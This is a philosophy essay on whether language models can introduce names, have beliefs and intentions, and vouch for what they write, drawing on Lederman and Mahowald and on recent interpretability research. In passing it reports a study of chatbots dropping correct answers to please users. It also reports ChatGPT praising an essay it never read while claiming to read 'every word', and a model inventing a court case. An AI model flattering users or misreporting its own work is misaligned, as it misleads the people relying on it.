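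Grindrod's discussion of Evans deals only with names already in use. Two examples cast doubt on the further claim that models can use names but can't start naming practices. You can give Robespierre a nickname without ever having met him, so being only a consumer of his name needn't stop anyone from inventing another. In the drawing task, the model seems to be more than a consumer. Grindrod denies that models are producers because they have no direct dealings with the things we name, but a model can make, inspect and change a picture made of text characters, so it is as well placed as anyone to supply information about that picture.

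### Is the name short for a description?

A bibliotechnist might also reject premise 5 and try to explain the name's reference by the surrounding text. "Committee of Public Safety" and "executed" inherit their meanings from the training data. Perhaps "Marion Starlight" is short for "the person who did all these things" and so gets its reference indirectly from older words. Koch's theory permits this, since it lets people name something by describing it.

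Something has to tie the name to the description. A person does this by deciding to use the name for whoever fits the description, but a model without attitudes doesn't decide anything. Putting a name next to a description isn't enough. In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, a student named Luke credits Peano with a proof that was really Gödel's, but his message is still about Peano. Similarly, GPT-4's text contains statements about Marion Starlight, but none stipulating that the name stands for whoever they fit.

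The details don't fit Robespierre perfectly, either. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with him. In the fuller quotation Lederman and Mahowald gave in February 2024, the famous pamphlet also argues for the rights of the third estate, which sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who lived until 1836. If the name refers to whoever fits every detail, it may refer to nobody. Robespierre probably fits best, but we still need to know why the best fit should determine who the name refers to here when it didn't for Peano.

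Sometimes a model does state the connection. A mathematical proof might contain "let *p* be the smallest prime factor of *n*", and in the drawing task a model could write that it will call the tall tower on the left "Blick". Many newer models also write out their working before they answer, and one might well note there that it has picked Robespierre and will call him Marion Starlight. The training data contain many sentences like these, so on Lederman and Mahowald's account new ones can inherit their meaning from them. The drawing may therefore be easier to explain this way than the guessing game, even though it is the stronger example against copying.

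But a sentence can be meaningful without giving anything a name. If someone photocopies a page that reads "I hereby name this ship the *Beagle*", the copy means what the original meant, but making it doesn't name another ship. A bibliotechnist would have to argue that introducing a name in writing is more like following a rule than like naming a ship. Once a text contains "let *p* be such-and-such", the conventions of mathematical English make later tokens of *p* stand for it, whatever produced the text. Stone and Stojnić, who think conventions settle much of what others leave to intentions, might be sympathetic. The argument is plausible for proofs, but it doesn't help with GPT-4's actual output, which contains no sentence introducing a name this way.

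### Denying that invented names refer

Lederman and Mahowald have "some sympathy" for another response, which is to reject premise 1. A bibliotechnist can accept their explanation of ordinary model text but deny that the names models invent refer to anything. This is much less drastic than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that all model output is meaningless, or Baggio and Murphy's view that neither models nor their words can refer. GPT-4's words about pamphlets and committees would keep their usual meanings, and only the invented name and the sentences that depend on it would be meaningless.

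A drawback of this view is that we have to call text meaningless when it seems meaningful. Someone who plays the guessing game and answers "Robespierre" appears to have got it right, but on this view there was no right answer. The prompt asked for true facts, and GPT-4 didn't supply any about Marion Starlight, because the name stood for no one. Lederman and Mahowald count the appearance of meaning as evidence, but not as decisive, since the wind can produce it too. The name may not stay meaningless for long, though. A player who starts calling Robespierre "Marion Starlight" has all the intentions that the standard theory requires, so the name refers from then on.

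This consequence is harder to accept for the proofs that Tyler Cowen mentioned to Gopnik. Mathematicians introduce letters for particular numbers, sets and functions, and models that write proofs do the same. Philosophers disagree about whether such letters are names. If they are, and if a model can't give them a reference, large parts of a correct proof would mean nothing until a person adopted its notation. A bibliotechnist could avoid this by making an exception for names that a text explicitly defines, and denying reference only to names like "Marion Starlight". But then convention alone could introduce some names, whereas the standard theory says that introducing a name takes an intention.

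## Do models have beliefs, and can they tell us things?

If a language model has intentions, it can introduce a name the same way we do, and we don't need a new theory of naming to explain how. On Kripke's account, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing, which they could also refer to without language, for example by pointing. A chatbot can't point, but Lederman and Mahowald suggest that GPT-4 could have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever "Robespierre" refers to. In the drawing task, a model could intend a name to refer to part of the picture it had just made.

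We would need a reason to think that models have intentions, though. Lederman and Mahowald find one in interpretationism, which they trace to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, having attitudes such as beliefs and intentions is just a matter of behaving in ways that those attitudes explain well, so a system's internal workings don't matter. Ancient people were right that their neighbours had beliefs even though they were mistaken about biology, and aliens with quite different insides could have beliefs too if they behaved much as we do.

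### Apples, coffee and Lu

Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations by three criteria:

- accuracy: the predictions are mostly right;
- power: the explanation makes predictions in many circumstances, which we can specify independently;
- tractability: the predictions are easy to work out.

An explanation's strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, and how good the explanation has to be may depend on the alternatives.

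We could explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to apply, but it gives us almost no predictions because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. Explaining the fall by gravity takes more calculation but is far more accurate and powerful. Desire is worth citing when we explain why a person buys coffee. If she wants coffee and believes that buying a cup is the best way to get it, we can predict that she won't want more after drinking a lot and that she may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but no one could use it to predict when a friend will want coffee.

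People can be wrong about which explanations are good. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, used simple pattern-matching to turn what users typed into follow-up questions. Lederman and Mahowald say that even if it fooled someone for an hour, that person would be wrong to credit it with beliefs. They describe ELIZA as a lookup table, and treating it as one lets us predict mistakes that we wouldn't expect from something with beliefs.

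Lederman and Mahowald think modern models are different. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to list Lu's features. It might answer that Lu is human, does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would include the training data, the word-prediction objective and the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), but we couldn't use it to predict the answer. We can predict it much more easily by assuming that the model believes what we told it about Lu and has some general beliefs about history professors. This works even when the model makes something up. If it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

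A bibliotechnist can also explain the list easily, since we could predict it from what people usually write about history professors. Lederman and Mahowald don't compare this explanation with theirs. To separate the two, we could tell the model that Lu, unusually, can't read French, and ask what Lu does with an untranslated letter. If the model has taken in what we said, it should have Lu look for a translator. If it is following the stereotype, it should have Lu read the letter. The bibliotechnist can reply that a sensible continuation of this text would mention a translator. But to work out which continuation is sensible, we would probably ask what someone who believed these things about Lu would write. The bibliotechnist's explanation would then rely on beliefs too, though they might be an imagined author's rather than the model's.

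If models have beliefs, those beliefs may be very modest. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many philosophical views rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs, and that few people fear such animals becoming superintelligent.

### How much do invented names add?

Lederman and Mahowald make two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that beliefs and desires explain much of what models do, such as solving word problems and keeping track of things in a story. This argument needs interpretationism, or something like it, to be true in order to conclude that models have attitudes.

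The argument from invented names doesn't depend on interpretationism. Anyone who thinks that introducing a name usually requires an intention should count it as evidence that models have attitudes if the names they invent refer. This evidence is stronger the more surprising it would be for those names to refer if models had no attitudes.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Say we start with a probability of 0.2 that models have attitudes. If they do, we think there is a 0.9 chance that their invented names refer, and if they don't, a 0.5 chance. On learning that the names refer, we should revise the probability of attitudes to

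(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.31.

Suppose someone produces a good theory of how names can refer without the namer having attitudes, and we raise the 0.5 to 0.8. The result falls to 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22, which is hardly more than we started with. So bibliotechnists can weaken the evidence against them by improving their account of how naming works without intentions, even if they don't prove it.

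The calculation also treats it as certain that the names refer, which it isn't. On the original numbers, the probability that they refer was 0.58 before we looked at any examples. If "Marion Starlight" raises it only to 0.7, the probability that models have attitudes rises to about 0.23 instead of 0.31.

Lederman and Mahowald became more cautious as they revised the paper. In the first version, from January 2024, they argued that invented names provide evidence that models "do in fact" have attitudes, and so have "a limited form of agency". They thought it "clear" that "Marion Starlight" referred to Robespierre. In the published version, they think it "plausibly" does, and they say in the abstract only that interpretationists "may hold" that models have attitudes. They still conclude that invented names provide "some evidence" for attitudes, which is about as much as the calculation supports.

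Lederman and Mahowald also made their definition of interpretationism less demanding. In January 2024 they defined it as the view that a system has attitudes only if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it has them and is rational. By September they required only a good explanation and no longer mentioned rationality. This condition is easier for a model to meet, but critics may also find such an undemanding theory easier to reject.

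### Inconsistent answers

If a model answered once that Lu was at Harvard, then that Lu was at a school in Lyon, and then that Lu was dead, we would learn nothing by saying that it had beliefs about Lu. Lederman and Mahowald accept this. They say that if a model were this inconsistent about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs at all.

Lederman and Mahowald don't think it matters much if beliefs and desires occasionally fail to explain what a model does. We explain shivering by biology, not by what the shiverer wants, and people make slips of the tongue and remember things that never happened. People still have beliefs, because beliefs explain enough of the rest of what they do. Lederman and Mahowald cite studies by Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) and Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) that found models often inconsistent, but those studies tested much weaker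 models than today's. The paper doesn't specify how inconsistent a model would have to be to lack beliefs.

Some inconsistency follows a pattern. Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that chatbots often abandon correct answers when users challenge them and repeat users' mistaken assumptions. An interpretationist could say that such a chatbot keeps its belief but wants to please. That is a reasonable explanation of how people behave, and it can predict when a chatbot will back down. But if we bring in the desire to please only after an answer has changed, it predicts nothing. We should be able to say beforehand which questions and which kinds of pressure will change the answer, and we should see signs of the original belief again once the pressure stops.

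### Can we read the machinery instead?

Lederman and Mahowald didn't expect research into the insides of models to weaken the case that models have beliefs. They noted that the methods typically involved training additional complex models, and they compared the resulting explanations to those of neuroscience or even atomic physics. Several findings from 2026 suggest that the insides of models are easier to read than these comparisons imply.

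These findings concern neurons, the small units in a network that each output a number. Many researchers had thought a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network to separate the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this view came largely from misreading early evidence. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Cammarata calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary and says the figure depends on where one sets the thresholds. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

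Other work supports this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" in both cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. Researchers may also no longer need the second network, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons work as well as the learned units for describing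 a model's computation with few parts.

None of this makes it easy to predict what a model will say about Lu, because so many neurons are involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep switched on per token for its predictions to get only slightly worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, nobody could read through 286,000 descriptions to find out whether the model will say Lu holds office hours. Some specialists also doubt how much the new work explains. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of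 a top model's workings.

Lederman and Mahowald's expectation has held up so far, though the explanation is now hard to use more because it has so many parts than because each part is obscure. Researchers could summarise it by saying that the neurons for universities, France and teaching are active. But this summary would hardly be a rival to the claim that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, since it might describe the same thing in terms of the model's internal workings.

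Researchers with full access to a model still find it useful to talk about what it thinks. Lindsey (2026) explained in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now spends part of its time describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction, and Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This fits the interpretationist picture well, although the team changed course mainly to get results that would help with safety soon.

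### If interpretationism is false

Many philosophers reject interpretationism, so it matters what other theories of belief imply. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main ones and conclude that, on most of them, some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires.

Their case, though, is about "language agents" rather than a language model by itself. A language agent is a program that combines a model with files for its observations, goals and plans. In Smallville, a simulated town built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

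According to *representationalism*, which may be the most popular theory of belief among philosophers of mind, believing something means having an inner state that represents it and helps cause behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the Smallville agent clearly qualifies, since its memory contains English sentences about the town and its goals, and these sentences affect what it does next. A model prompted with a sentence about Lu has no such memory file, so any general beliefs about history professors would have to be somewhere in its weights.

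For a representationalist, the research on neurons could therefore be evidence that models have beliefs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. These look like inner states that represent something and affect what the model writes. But beliefs are about whole facts, such as *that Denver is the capital of Colorado*, and a neuron that represents Colorado doesn't represent that fact.

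*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to reason, as if it were true. They will mostly agree with interpretationists about models. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view a system without consciousness could be at best a borderline believer. If we define belief by its role in a scientific theory of human psychology, models may not have beliefs because they work so differently from us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report both exceptions but give them little weight.

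### Who vouches for a new sentence?

We learn most of what we know from *testimony*, that is, from other people telling us things. Someone who tells you that the last train leaves at eleven vouches for it, and you can blame them if they are wrong and you miss the train. Lederman and Mahowald offer no theory of testimony, but whether a model is more like a library or a librarian affects who vouches for what we learn from it. A librarian who answers from her own knowledge vouches for the answer herself, whereas a library passes on what the writers of its books vouched for.

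If a language model is like a library, it isn't obvious who vouches for a new sentence it produces. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, "Plato was born in 1564" can inherit its meaning from people who wrote about Plato and people who wrote about Shakespeare's birth. But those people vouched only for what they wrote, not for this sentence. The same applies to a true sentence put together in this way.

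The gap is even clearer with opinions. ChatGPT called one of Amanda Guinzburg's essays "a stunning piece" without having retrieved its text. As Stone and Stojnić point out, we normally use words like "stunning" to express our own judgement of something we know first-hand. Here, ChatGPT had no reader's judgement to pass on. Stone and Stojnić treat whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words as a separate, harder question.

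One view, which we can call the proxy view, is that the model speaks for the company that made it, as a press officer speaks for a minister. The company would then vouch for what the model writes, whether or not the model has beliefs. But a press officer knows roughly what the minister is prepared to stand behind, while no one at the company has considered most of what its chatbot writes. A thermometer's maker can stand behind readings nobody has seen because it promises that the instrument is accurate, but chatbot companies usually warn users that answers may be wrong. The view works better where a business has checked what its system will say on some subject, such as opening hours, and presents the answers as its own.

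People can also learn from a text that nobody vouches for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that model output is literally meaningless, accept that people gain knowledge from it. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view "bat" means nothing here, but you pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. You then take "bat" to mean the animal rather than the sports equipment, because that reading makes the answer relevant and is more likely to teach you something. They say that what you learn isn't testimony, and they leave open how it amounts to knowledge. They also ask whether you would still be justified in relying on the answer if you mistook it for an assertion.

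Pretending explains how we choose an interpretation of a chatbot's output, but not why we should believe the output. To believe it, we need some reason to think the chatbot is reliable on the subject, as we have with a good thermometer. A bibliotechnist can accept this and still hold that the output has meaning. So the fact that people learn from chatbots isn't much of a reason to think of chatbots as librarians.

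Having beliefs wouldn't be enough to make a model a librarian in the sense that matters for testimony. Even if sardines have beliefs, they can't vouch for anything. Vouching seems to require at least an intention to communicate something, and perhaps also the ability to take responsibility for it. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer named Lee whose court brief cited "Matter of Bourguignon", a case that a language model had made up. Lee had to answer for the citation because lawyers are supposed to find and read the cases they cite, and because she could lose her licence, whereas the model had none to lose. On anotherpanacea's view, a model's sentence can be about the world before anyone is answerable for it, and Lee became answerable for the citation when she put it in her brief.

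Whether a model has beliefs affects what we can accuse it of. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays. This was false, but it was a lie only if ChatGPT believed that it wasn't reading them.
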